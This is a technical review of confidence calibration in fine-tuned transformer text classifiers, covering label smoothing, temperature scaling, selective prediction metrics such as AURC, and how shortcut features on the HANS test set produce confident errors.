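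Label smoothing changes what the model learns to output. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 on the given label. Desai and Durrett asked for 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the other labels. If a label's true probability is p and there are K labels, the best output is now

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) / (K − 1).

With label smoothing and three labels, a model should give 0.9 to a label that is certain and 0.645 to one with a true probability of 0.7. This makes the model somewhat underconfident, which improves calibration if its confidence would otherwise be too high but worsens it if its confidence was about right. With smoothing, RoBERTa's ECE fell from 11.9% to 2.1% on HellaSWAG, but rose from 1.9% to 6.4% on SNLI and from 1.8% to 8.8% on SWAG.

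### Why another study found much larger errors

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They sorted newsgroup posts into 15 topics with a convolutional network, an older and smaller design, and with BERT. BERT raised the accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4%, but also the ECE from 4.0% to 9.5%. On six test sets that resembled the training data, drawn from three collections, BERT's ECE ranged from 6.7% to 11.6%.

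| Study | Dataset | Training items | Labels | Maximum epochs | BERT's accuracy | BERT's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and Durrett | SNLI | 549,368 | 3 | 3 | 90.0% | 2.5% |
| Desai and Durrett | QQP | 363,871 | 2 | 3 | 90.3% | 2.7% |
| Desai and Durrett | SWAG | 73,547 | 4 | 3 | 79.4% | 2.5% |
| Kong and colleagues | Newsgroup posts | 9,051 | 20 | 10 | 84.6% | 11.6% |
| Kong and colleagues | Scientific articles | 22,552 | 134 | 10 | 79.4% | 6.7% |
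| Kong and colleagues | Yahoo questions | 20,000 | 10 | 5 | 71.9% | 10.5% |

Both results hold up in further tests. He et al. repeated Desai and Durrett's three tasks with RoBERTa and got ECEs of 2.2%, 2.4% and 1.4% on familiar text. Kim et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa on the newsgroup posts and got an ECE of 9.5%.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies used the smaller version of BERT. Different bins are also an unlikely cause. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, however many bins there are.

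Differences in accuracy explain part of the variation in expected calibration error (ECE) between datasets. An overconfident classifier's ECE can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't be higher than 1. That limit is 10% on SNLI and 28% on the Yahoo questions. But BERT's ECE was 2.5% on the SWAG questions and 6.7% on the scientific articles, even though its accuracy was 79.4% on both.

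The most plausible remaining causes are the amount of training data and the number of passes through it. A model trained on 9,000 posts for up to ten epochs can soon label nearly every training text correctly, and after that the loss falls mainly through larger logits. Training on half a million sentence pairs for three epochs leaves much less opportunity to lower the loss this way. The datasets also differ in number of labels and kind of text, and neither study varied these factors one at a time.

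Kim and colleagues did vary the amount of data, training RoBERTa for ten epochs on either 10% or all of each collection.

| Dataset | Error rate, 10% of data | ECE, 10% of data | Error rate, all data | ECE, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 6.0% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Film review sentences (SST2) | 8.8% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Newsgroup posts | 23.4% | 11.4% | 14.0% | 9.5% |

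More training data lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) every time, but it also lowered the error rate. When classifying question types, the model trained on all the data had an ECE nearly as large as its error rate, as happens when a classifier is almost certain of every prediction, including the wrong ones. Much of the improvement in ECE therefore came from making fewer errors.

The two 2020 studies also used different kinds of unfamiliar text. In the shifted sets of Desai and Durrett, every item still had a correct label among the options. Kong and colleagues used texts for which no available label was right, such as posts from five topics missing from the training data, and BERT often labelled them with high confidence. The ECE is of little use on such texts because every prediction is wrong. Kong and colleagues instead measured how well a confidence threshold of up to 0.5 picked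 out these texts, so a model's result depends on how low it scores them as well as how well it ranks them.

A model can be well calibrated on text similar to its training data but overconfident on text that has no correct label. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Quora question pairs by He and colleagues, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.4% on similar pairs. After three epochs of fine-tuning, its average confidence was close to 100% on Wikipedia passages, which aren't question pairs.

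### Changing how the model trains

In Kong and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing lowered the ECE on familiar text for all six test sets, to between 3.6% and 6.2%. This fits with the harm that Desai and Durrett saw, because lowering confidence by several points helps when it is ten points too high but hurts when it is only two points too high.

Another remedy adds a penalty to the loss when the model concentrates its probability on one label. The result depends largely on the strength of the penalty. Kong and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 5, picked the one with the lowest ECE on held-out data, and cut the ECE on newsgroup posts from 11.6% to 6.1%. Kim and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, because larger ones had hurt accuracy, and their ECE on the same collection fell only from 9.5% to 9.4%.

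Training on the Brier score instead of cross-entropy weakens the push towards extreme confidence. With two labels and a correct prediction at confidence p, the gradient that widens the logit gap is 1 − p under cross-entropy and 2p(1 − p)² under the Brier score's squared error. At a confidence of 0.99, the squared-error gradient is about 50 times smaller. In tests by Kim and colleagues, switching to the Brier score lowered RoBERTa's ECE on newsgroup posts from 9.5% to 7.1%, with no loss of accuracy. With only a tenth of the training data, the switch reduced accuracy somewhat, for example by 1.7 points on film review sentences.

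Focal loss works similarly, giving less weight to texts that the model already labels correctly with high confidence. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, tested it on news stories that can carry several topics at once. The classifier gives each topic its own probability, and their version of the ECE gives equal weight to topics the classifier assigns and topics it doesn't, so the figures aren't comparable with the others in this section. Focal loss lowered BERT's calibration error from 7.8% to 5.4% and slightly improved its classification. Methods meant to help with rare topics made calibration worse. For instance, giving positive examples more weight the rarer their topic was raised the error to 14.8%.

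He and colleagues argued that fine-tuning worsens calibration by overwriting features that help the model represent uncertainty. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa is fairly well calibrated at its original task of predicting hidden words. Its ECE on Wikipedia text was 3.9%, and still only 4.3% when they hid half the words. They tested several ways to preserve these features during fine-tuning.

The most successful method on shifted text was to keep training the model to predict hidden words alongside the classification task, with the original model's predictions as the targets. On pairs of tweets, this cut the ECE from 10.1% to 1.3% without reducing accuracy, though accuracy on the familiar Quora questions (QQP) fell by 0.8 points. The results for LoRA fit the explanation less well. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so it should preserve the original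 features. It lowered the ECE on SNLI and QQP but raised it from 1.4% to 5.1% on SWAG, and accuracy fell by two to four points on the three familiar test sets.

Kong and colleagues' own method creates two kinds of artificial training examples. Some lie between two real texts and have blended labels, and others are heavily distorted and have a target that gives every label equal probability. The method reduced the ECE to between 3.0% and 4.4% on the six test sets. Kim and colleagues combined the Brier loss, the confidence penalty and blended examples, which reduced the ECE on newsgroup posts to 5.1% with almost the same accuracy as ordinary training.

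### Measurements on newer models

Recent results look more like those of Kong and colleagues than those of Desai and Durrett. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two emotion classifiers, both based on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on social media posts in five languages. The classifiers' average ECEs were 12.9% and 13.4% on test posts from the same dataset as the training posts, and 22.6% and 19.5% on posts from other datasets.

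Piccolo and colleagues trained their classifiers in a way that should produce overconfidence. Most of their ten datasets had fewer than 4,000 training posts, and training could run for 20 epochs. They kept the epoch with the best classification score on held-out posts, not the one with the lowest loss. The best temperature averaged 2.8, whereas Desai and Durrett found values of 1.0 to 1.4 for BERT and RoBERTa on familiar text. The training loss also gave extra weight to rare emotions, but removing the effect of those weights did not change the calibration.

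There is less evidence on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT that can read much longer texts, than on the older XLM-R, but it also points to overconfidence. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text, built on the large version of ModernBERT, that needed a temperature of 2.15 after a single epoch of training. This is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because the team used a loss that rewards good ranking and does not directly train the scores to match probabilities.

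*Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) gives results for ModernFinBERT, which labels financial texts as positive, neutral or negative. The model was right on 65.5% of texts where its confidence was at least 0.90, so it was overconfident on those texts by at least 24 percentage points. It was right on only 44.9% of texts where its confidence was below 0.60, so higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. Some of the apparent errors may reflect debatable labels, as the study calls for several annotators and an independent sample.

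The main change since 2020 is that the finding that fine-tuned transformers are well calibrated seems to apply more narrowly. It holds when the training set is large and training is short, but newer encoders are still poorly calibrated when fine-tuned on small training sets.

Not every classifier is overconfident, though. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE of 51.5% for a classifier built with SetFit, a method for training on few examples. Its scores all lay between 0.15 and 0.65 before correction and covered the whole range from 0 to 1 afterwards, which suggests they had been far too low. Recent image models may also be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), their ECE fell as images became more distorted, while that of older networks rose. Falling accuracy would lower the ECE of a model whose confidence was too low to begin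 with.

### How much temperature scaling corrects

On familiar text, temperature scaling often removes most of the calibration error. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that it cut the ECE of a fact-checking classifier from 11.4% to 1.6%. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) tested it on RoBERTa, which judged whether two database entries describe the same thing. The ECE fell on every dataset, but the change was statistically significant on only four. The best temperatures were usually above 1, as expected for an overconfident model. Scaling helps little when the scores are already well calibrated. A news classifier tested by Guo and colleagues had an ECE of 0.85% before scaling and 0.91% after.

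Temperature scaling helped less in Kong and colleagues' experiments, where it removed between 30% and 60% of BERT's ECE. It helped least on the newsgroup posts, where ECE fell from 11.6% to 8.2%. A single temperature can correct logits that are too large overall, but it can't correct a gap between confidence and accuracy that varies from one kind of text to another. The newsgroup test posts may also differ from the held-out posts used to fit the temperature, since the standard version of this collection puts later posts in the test set.

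The choice of texts for fitting the temperature matters even more when the classifier is used on text from a new source. Piccolo and colleagues tested this on posts from unfamiliar datasets. A temperature fitted on posts from the classifier's own dataset lowered the ECE from about 20% to between 10% and 12%, while one fitted on labelled posts from the new dataset lowered it to 5.9%. An organisation that wants to read the scores as probabilities on a new kind of text therefore needs some labelled examples of that text, even if it never retrains the classifier.

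## Why recalibration rarely changes which errors are caught

Temperature scaling often removes most of a classifier's calibration error, but it rarely changes which mistakes a confidence threshold can catch. If scaling lowers a wrong prediction's score from 0.97 to 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 will now reject it. But scaling also lowers the scores of correct predictions that had similar scores, so the threshold rejects many of those too. If an organisation then lowers the threshold to accept as many texts as before, it will accept almost the same texts, including the errors.

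### Why the order stays the same

Recalibrating a trained classifier usually means replacing each confidence score c with a new score f(c). Suppose f is strictly increasing, so a higher c always gives a higher f(c).

1. If text A scored above text B before, it still does. If they were tied, they still are.
2. This holds for every pair of texts, so sorting them by score gives the same list.
3. Accepting a given share of the texts means taking that share from the top of the list. The accepted texts are therefore the same, and so are the errors among them.

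Recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function f does not change the selective risk at any coverage, the AUROC, the AURC or the excess AURC. A threshold of t on the old scores accepts the same texts as a threshold of f(t) on the new ones.

With two labels, temperature scaling is always a rescaling of this kind. If d is the gap between the winning logit and the other one, and T is the temperature, then

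confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

A larger gap d gives a higher confidence at any temperature, so changing the temperature doesn't change how the texts rank by confidence. For example, a temperature of 2 turns confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.91, 0.75 and 0.55.

Rounding creates a small exception. Confidence stored as a 32-bit number rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17, or about 8 in the 16-bit format called half precision. All texts beyond that point are tied, and dividing their logits before the softmax can separate them again. Ranking texts by the gap itself avoids the ties without recalibration.

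### Three or more labels

With more labels, the confidence depends on the gap between the winning logit and each of the others:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)),

where d_j is the winner's lead over label j. Two texts can now change places.

| Logits | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2.8, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The winning label has one close rival in the top row and two weaker ones in the bottom row. A rival whose logit is d below the winner's has a weight of exp(−d/T) relative to the winner, so raising the temperature T increases the weights of weaker rivals by a larger factor. Going from 1 to 2 multiplies the weight by 2.7 for a rival that is 2 below the winner and by 4.1 for one that is 2.8 below. The two texts swap places in the confidence ranking at a temperature of about 1.15. Confidence ranks texts by the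 winner's lead over the runner-up when the temperature is near zero, and by its lead over the average logit when the temperature is very high.

Two texts swap places in the confidence ranking whenever the temperature at which their confidences are equal is between 1 and the chosen temperature. In the example, any temperature above 1.15 is enough. Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example and argue that such swaps are very rare, because two texts have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This only weakly supports their conclusion, since a crossing anywhere in that range causes a swap. How often swaps happen, and whether they help, depends on the classifier's logits and has to be measured.

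### How binning can damage the ranking

Some recalibration methods never reverse the order of two confidence scores but can make them equal. Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy of that bin on held-out texts. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases but usually has flat stretches, and every score on a flat stretch gets the same new value.

Suppose a classifier gives 700 of 1,000 texts a confidence above 0.9, and 28 of those 700 labels are wrong. Only five of the errors are among the 500 texts with the highest confidence, so an organisation that used the original scores to accept half the texts would have a selective risk of 1%. After binning, all 700 texts score 0.96, so the scores no longer rank them. Picking 500 of them at random would include 20 errors on average, a selective risk of 4%.

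Small bins can even reverse the order. If the classifier happens to be right more often on held-out texts scored between 0.8 and 0.9 than on those scored above 0.9, binning gives the lower range the higher recalibrated score. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for selective prediction, and suggest adding tiny random numbers to scores to break ties. Breaking ties by the original confidence is better, because it is already available and restores the order within each bin.

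They also advise against vector scaling, which adjusts each label's logit separately and can change both the order of the texts and the predicted labels. They cite experiments by Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered the AUROC.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

If rescaling doesn't change the ranking, something else must explain why the ranking is imperfect. Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with the oracle used for the excess AURC, which accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. The gap at coverage c is the oracle's accuracy minus the classifier's. For example, a classifier that is right on 80% of all texts and on 93% of the 70% it is most confident about has a gap of 7 percentage points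 at 70% coverage. The excess AURC is the average gap over all coverages.

They prove an upper bound on the gap with a separate term for each of five sources:

gap ≤ label noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + residual slack.

| Source | What it covers | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Errors on accepted texts that even the best possible classifier would make, because the text doesn't settle the label | Several annotators per text |
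| Approximation error | Accuracy lost on accepted texts because the classifier doesn't predict the most likely label | A stronger model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting texts with a lower chance of being right than others the classifier declines | Scores that use more information |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a finite test set | More labelled texts |
| Residual slack | Mainly incomplete training and distribution shift | Better training, or adapting the model to the new texts |

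A strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores does not change the ranking error, because the classifier still accepts the same texts at any given coverage. Every text has some true chance that the classifier's label for it is right, and the best achievable ranking sorts texts by that chance. If the texts this ranking would accept at 70% coverage have an average chance of 96%, and those the classifier accepts have 93%, the ranking error is 3 points both before and after the rescaling.

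The oracle is a stricter standard than the best achievable ranking because it ranks predictions by their actual outcomes. Suppose every prediction has an 80% chance of being right. No score could separate errors from correct predictions in advance, so the ranking error is zero, but the gap to the oracle at 50% coverage is still 20 points. No confidence score can therefore close the whole gap.

The bound is too loose to show how much each source contributes. Label noise and approximation error, as the table describes them, add up to the selective risk. The gap can never exceed the selective risk, so the inequality would hold even without the ranking term. Rabanser and Papernot call the bound an "error budget", but it is more useful as a checklist of causes.

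Choosing the threshold from a limited number of held-out texts is a smaller source of variation. With a target coverage of c and m held-out texts, the coverage on new texts differs from the target by roughly √(c(1 − c)/m). For a target of 80% and 500 texts, that is about 2 percentage points.

### Tests on images and a language model

Rabanser and Papernot's main experiments use images and artificial data, not text. They trained three networks of different sizes to sort photographs into 100 categories. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. They found the same when the networks had to identify car models in photographs, even though the 196 possible labels gave temperature scaling plenty of room to reorder the photographs by confidence.

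Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than any other method tested, because the average can reorder the cases. The gap was wider for less capable networks, for images whose labels annotators disagreed about, and for more distorted test images.

A preliminary test on language models used two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. Confidence was the softmax probability of the answer's first token, which makes the task resemble classification. On the smaller model, temperature scaling again lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) without narrowing the gap, while combining five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

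The larger Gemma model had a smaller gap, which the researchers attribute to its greater capacity. But the scale of excess AURC changes with accuracy, so each value should be compared with the excess AURC of a random ranking, which is −a ln a for accuracy a.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
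| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 4 billion parameters | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 12 billion parameters | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

Relative to a random ranking, the larger model was no better at putting its errors last. It simply made fewer of them.

The difficulty of the questions made a much bigger difference. On the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions, the smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018, and on the noisiest quarter it was 0.316. A random ranking can't have an expected excess above 0.37 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the confidence was little better than random at best. Label noise may not fully explain the gap. The experiment sorted questions by how far people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter could also contain clear questions that language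 models tend to get wrong.

### What happened to BERT at fixed thresholds

Tests on BERT show the same pattern in text classification. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to make a transformer pay less attention to words whose representations are unstable. To evaluate it, they also measured ordinary fine-tuned BERT with and without temperature scaling. One task was sentence inference on MNLI, with three labels. Another, on SQuAD 2.0, was to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question, with two labels. The table gives coverage at three thresholds and accuracy on the accepted cases.

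| Task | Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy | Coverage after scaling | Accuracy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.9 | 38.6% | 88.2% | 18.0% | 94.3% |
| MNLI | 0.8 | 55.9% | 84.5% | 38.2% | 88.5% |
| MNLI | 0.7 | 70.0% | 80.3% | 55.2% | 84.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.9 | 47.4% | 70.0% | 0% | none accepted |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.8 | 64.7% | 69.7% | 3.7% | 67.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.7 | 77.8% | 68.5% | 18.2% | 67.0% |

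On MNLI, scaling barely changed the AURC, which went from 0.1446 to 0.1441. At a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on accepted cases rose from 88.2% to 94.3%, but the classifier accepted less than half as many cases, so a fair comparison requires equal coverage. After scaling, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 38.2% of cases with 88.5% accuracy, almost the same coverage and accuracy as 0.9 gave before.

On SQuAD 2.0, the original scores ranked cases too poorly for any rescaling to turn them into a useful filter. Raising the threshold on those scores from 0.7 to 0.9 withheld another 1,802 cases, but 66% of those were right, compared with 70% of the cases that remained. Scaling can't reorder cases when there are only two labels, so the 1,078 cases that scored above 0.7 after scaling were also the most confident before it. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the next 1,739.

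After scaling, no SQuAD 2.0 case reached a confidence of 0.9. This is more a correct warning than a fault in the method, because no group in the table was right much more than 70% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues also tested BERT on texts from other sources. The AURC stayed the same to four decimal places with two labels and shifted slightly with three, which closely fits the invariance argument.

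| Test set | Labels | ECE | ECE after scaling | AURC | AURC after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2 | 0.187 | 0.079 | 0.3186 | 0.3186 |
| IMDb film reviews | 2 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 0.0640 | 0.0640 |
| MNLI | 3 | 0.082 | 0.015 | 0.1446 | 0.1441 |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.1772 | 0.1760 |
| ANLI, a deliberately hard set | 3 | 0.421 | 0.341 | 0.7130 | 0.7126 |

On another dataset, HANS, temperature scaling changed even the accuracy, from 48.1% to 48.4%. HANS has two labels where the classifier has three, so the evaluation presumably added two of the three probabilities. A high temperature pushes all three towards 1/3, so the sum of two can exceed the remaining one even if it was smaller before scaling. Temperature scaling is therefore likely to change some predictions when labels are merged after the softmax.

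This BERT was unusually weak on MNLI. Its accuracy was about 72%, while Desai and Durrett's BERT reached 73.5% on MNLI even though it was trained on a different dataset. A properly trained model would have different coverages and accuracies at each threshold. The invariance with two labels follows from arithmetic, regardless of the model's quality, but the tiny shifts with three labels might not carry over to a better model.

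Hossain and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method keeps more cases than temperature scaling at the same threshold. This is a poor basis for comparison because any method that raises all the scores would also keep more cases. On MNLI, their method had an AURC of 0.1483, slightly worse than plain BERT's.

### Why calibration still matters for thresholds

Calibration is still useful for selective prediction because it helps people choose the threshold, particularly when they reason from costs. Suppose again that a wrong label costs ten times as much as checking a case by hand, so that accepting a label makes sense when its chance of being right is above 0.9. The table shows what that rule would have cost on the 4,908 MNLI test cases, with one check as the unit.

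| Policy | Cases checked | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every case | 4,908 | 0 | 4,908 |
| Accept above 0.9, original scores | 3,015 | 223 | 5,245 |
| Accept above 0.9, scaled scores | 4,027 | 50 | 4,527 |

The rule costs more than checking everything when it uses the original scores, but saves money when it uses the scaled scores. An organisation could get the same saving with the original scores by testing several thresholds on labelled cases. But temperature scaling needs a labelled sample only once, and the scaled scores can then be used with many different costs, which helps when a mistake matters more in some cases than in others.

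Calibration can also change which errors get caught when scores from several classifiers go into one queue. For example, one classifier might handle emails and another chat messages, while staff check the least confident tenth of all cases. If the email classifier is right on only 80% of the cases it scores 0.95, and the chat classifier is right on 90% of those it scores 0.90, these emails rank above these chats despite being wrong more often. Recalibrating each classifier separately moves the emails below the chats without changing the order within either group. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumed a single function for all scores, and here each classifier has its own. The same can happen with a single classifier if developers fit a separate temperature for each kind of text.

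*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* makes a different case for calibration, arguing that it affects which thresholds are useful. The paper uses labelled texts to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate, and the guarantee holds however badly calibrated the scores are. But after temperature scaling spread out the classifier's bunched scores, the risk-coverage curve became smoother, and more thresholds gave a workable balance of risk and coverage. Spreading scores out helps someone who tries only round thresholds such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but trying every observed score already gives the same options without scaling, except where scaling reorders the texts.

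### The dispute over whether calibration helps or harms

Published findings on calibration and selective prediction appear to conflict. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, concluded that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reached the same conclusion and extended it to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, Rabanser and Papernot cite a study of 523 image classifiers by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) as finding that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction.

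Much of the conflict comes from grouping methods that rescale a finished classifier's scores with methods that change its training. Zhu and colleagues report clear harm from changes to training. These changes produce a different network with different logits, so the invariance argument doesn't apply. The table shows their results for a 110-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. The last column gives the share of errors accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of correct predictions.

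| Training method | AUROC | AURC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.010 | 45% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.011 | 46% |
| Blended training examples (mixup) | 0.869 | 0.015 | 41% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.025 | 45% |

Label smoothing did the most damage to the ranking on all four networks that Zhu and colleagues tested on these photographs. They explain that such methods often reduce overconfidence only by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can bring the scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. Judging by the last column, the harm seems to depend on how an organisation uses the scores. At a threshold that accepts nearly all the right predictions, label smoothing let through no more errors than ordinary training. The damage was higher up the ranking, which matters to someone who accepts only the most confident cases.

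Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not improve error detection, while Galil and colleagues found some improvement. Both results are possible with many labels, because a new temperature can reorder the cases for better or worse. The 523 classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied choose among 1,000 labels, which allows far more reordering than the ten categories in the table.

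These experiments all use images, so they are only indirect evidence about text. With two labels, such as spam and not spam, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking, so the dispute does not matter. It could matter for a classifier that assigns one of several hundred occupation codes. Developers of such a classifier can compare the AURC before and after scaling on held-out texts. They could also use one temperature for ranking, chosen to minimise the AURC, and another for reading the scores as probabilities.

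## Where confident errors come from

Cross-entropy training explains why a classifier's scores are high in general, but not why some wrong predictions score higher than most right ones. Often the misclassified text shares a feature with training texts that had a different label, and the classifier gives that feature too much weight. Sometimes the classifier is right and the label in the test set is wrong. Recalibration leaves nearly every error at the same rank, including those near the top.

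### Shortcuts that usually work

A shortcut is a feature that often accompanies a label in the training data but doesn't make the label correct. In sentence inference, shared words are an easy shortcut. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and the second sentence uses only words from the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

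In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined three shortcuts of this kind. Each is a special case of the one above it in the table. The table also gives the number of MNLI training pairs that fit each shortcut and the number that contradict it.

| Shortcut | The first sentence supposedly implies | A pair that breaks it | Training pairs that fit | Training pairs that break it |
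|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

In MNLI, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, the right label is "implies" 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care", so a classifier can handle them with a second shortcut. Among the remaining pairs, "implies" is right 94% of the time. A classifier that used both shortcuts and labeled these pairs "implies" with a confidence of 0.94 would be well calibrated on text like MNLI, but it would get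 every remaining exception wrong with that same confidence.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to separate the shortcuts from real inference. They wrote 30 sentence templates, half of which fit a shortcut and half of which don't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They kept the sentences plausible and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training set. BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, classified 84% of ordinary MNLI test pairs correctly, but its accuracy on HANS depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer.

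| Shortcut | BERT's accuracy where it works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT was never right on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". The sentences contain enough information to answer correctly, since three linguists were right on 97% of a sample. Paid crowd workers were right on only 76%, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair, so they don't seem to have used the same shortcuts as BERT.

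The training data seems to be the main cause. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of the MNLI training set, BERT's accuracy on every part of HANS rose to about 100%, with no loss on MNLI. The improvement didn't always extend to new constructions. On pairs that matched a comparison such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with the same sentence with the animals swapped, the added training data raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

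### How confident BERT was on HANS

McCoy and colleagues measured accuracy but not how it related to confidence. Hossain and colleagues ran their fine-tuned BERT on the same 30,000 HANS pairs and reported results at three confidence thresholds. Subtracting the counts at one threshold from those at the next gives the accuracy in each range of confidence.

| Confidence | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
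| Above 0.9 | 6,626 | 48% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 9,655 | 50% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 6,226 | 46% |
| Below 0.7 | 7,493 | 47% |

Confidence carried almost no information about which predictions were right. More than 3,400 errors scored above 0.9, and the AURC was 0.529, slightly worse than the 0.519 expected from ranking the predictions at random. Accepting only the most confident fifth of these labels would have given about the same error rate as accepting them all.

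Hossain and colleagues also found that, where the shortcuts fail, their BERT was right on 18% of the lexical overlap pairs, 24% of the subsequence pairs and 34% of the constituent pairs. They report that UAT-LITE, their method for reducing attention to words with unstable representations, raised these figures to 30%, 27% and 56%. They interpret this as a sign that the method resists misleading evidence.

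The rest of their figures don't support that reading. Half the pairs in each group are real implications, so we can calculate from the overall accuracy how often each model predicted "implies" for both kinds of pair.

| Shortcut | BERT, real implications | BERT, others | UAT-LITE, real implications | UAT-LITE, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 83% | 82% | 67% | 70% |
| Subsequence | 69% | 76% | 68% | 73% |
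| Constituent | 61% | 66% | 40% | 44% |

Neither model could tell real implications from the others. UAT-LITE mostly just predicted "implies" less often, which raised accuracy on pairs where a shortcut gives the wrong answer and lowered it where the shortcut gives the right one. On constituent pairs, accuracy on real implications fell from 61% to 40%.

This BERT model performed poorly even on ordinary MNLI pairs, and it followed the shortcuts less consistently than the one McCoy and colleagues trained. Its confidence scores didn't usefully rank its predictions on HANS, but the result might therefore differ for a better-trained model, which could be even more confident when a shortcut applies.

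### Low calibration error and reliance on shortcuts

A shortcut can improve calibration on familiar text because predictions based on it are confident and usually right. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) reported that models with a lower ECE tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five transformers, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the three tokens that influenced it most were among the 5% of tokens most strongly associated with the predicted label.

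Their examples show how such cues can mislead. One classifier labelled a story about the United States seeking better ties with oil-rich Venezuela as business instead of world news, presumably because of words like "oil". Another treated "What do bats eat?" as a request for a description, when the right label was "entity".

The link between lower ECE and more reliance on shortcuts is weaker across models than the conclusion suggests. It is clearest on CoLA, where a classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT relied on shortcuts for 67% of its predictions there and had an ECE of 0.11, while DeBERTa, a later related model, relied on them for 54% and had an ECE of 0.22. But across the five models, lower ECE goes with more shortcuts on only three of the eight tasks. It goes with fewer on four, and on the last, AG News, all five models have the same ECE. On TREC, where a classifier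 identifies the type of a question, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut-based predictions, 97%, and by far the highest ECE, 0.39.

Some of the ECEs are also hard to believe. RoBERTa's ECE on film review sentences was 0.45, although its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was about 94%. That ECE is more than ten times what Kim and colleagues measured. It is also far above the error rate, which is the highest ECE an overconfident classifier can have. The calculation may have used the probability of one fixed label instead of the probability of the predicted label. If so, the results for all four two-label tasks, including CoLA, are unreliable.

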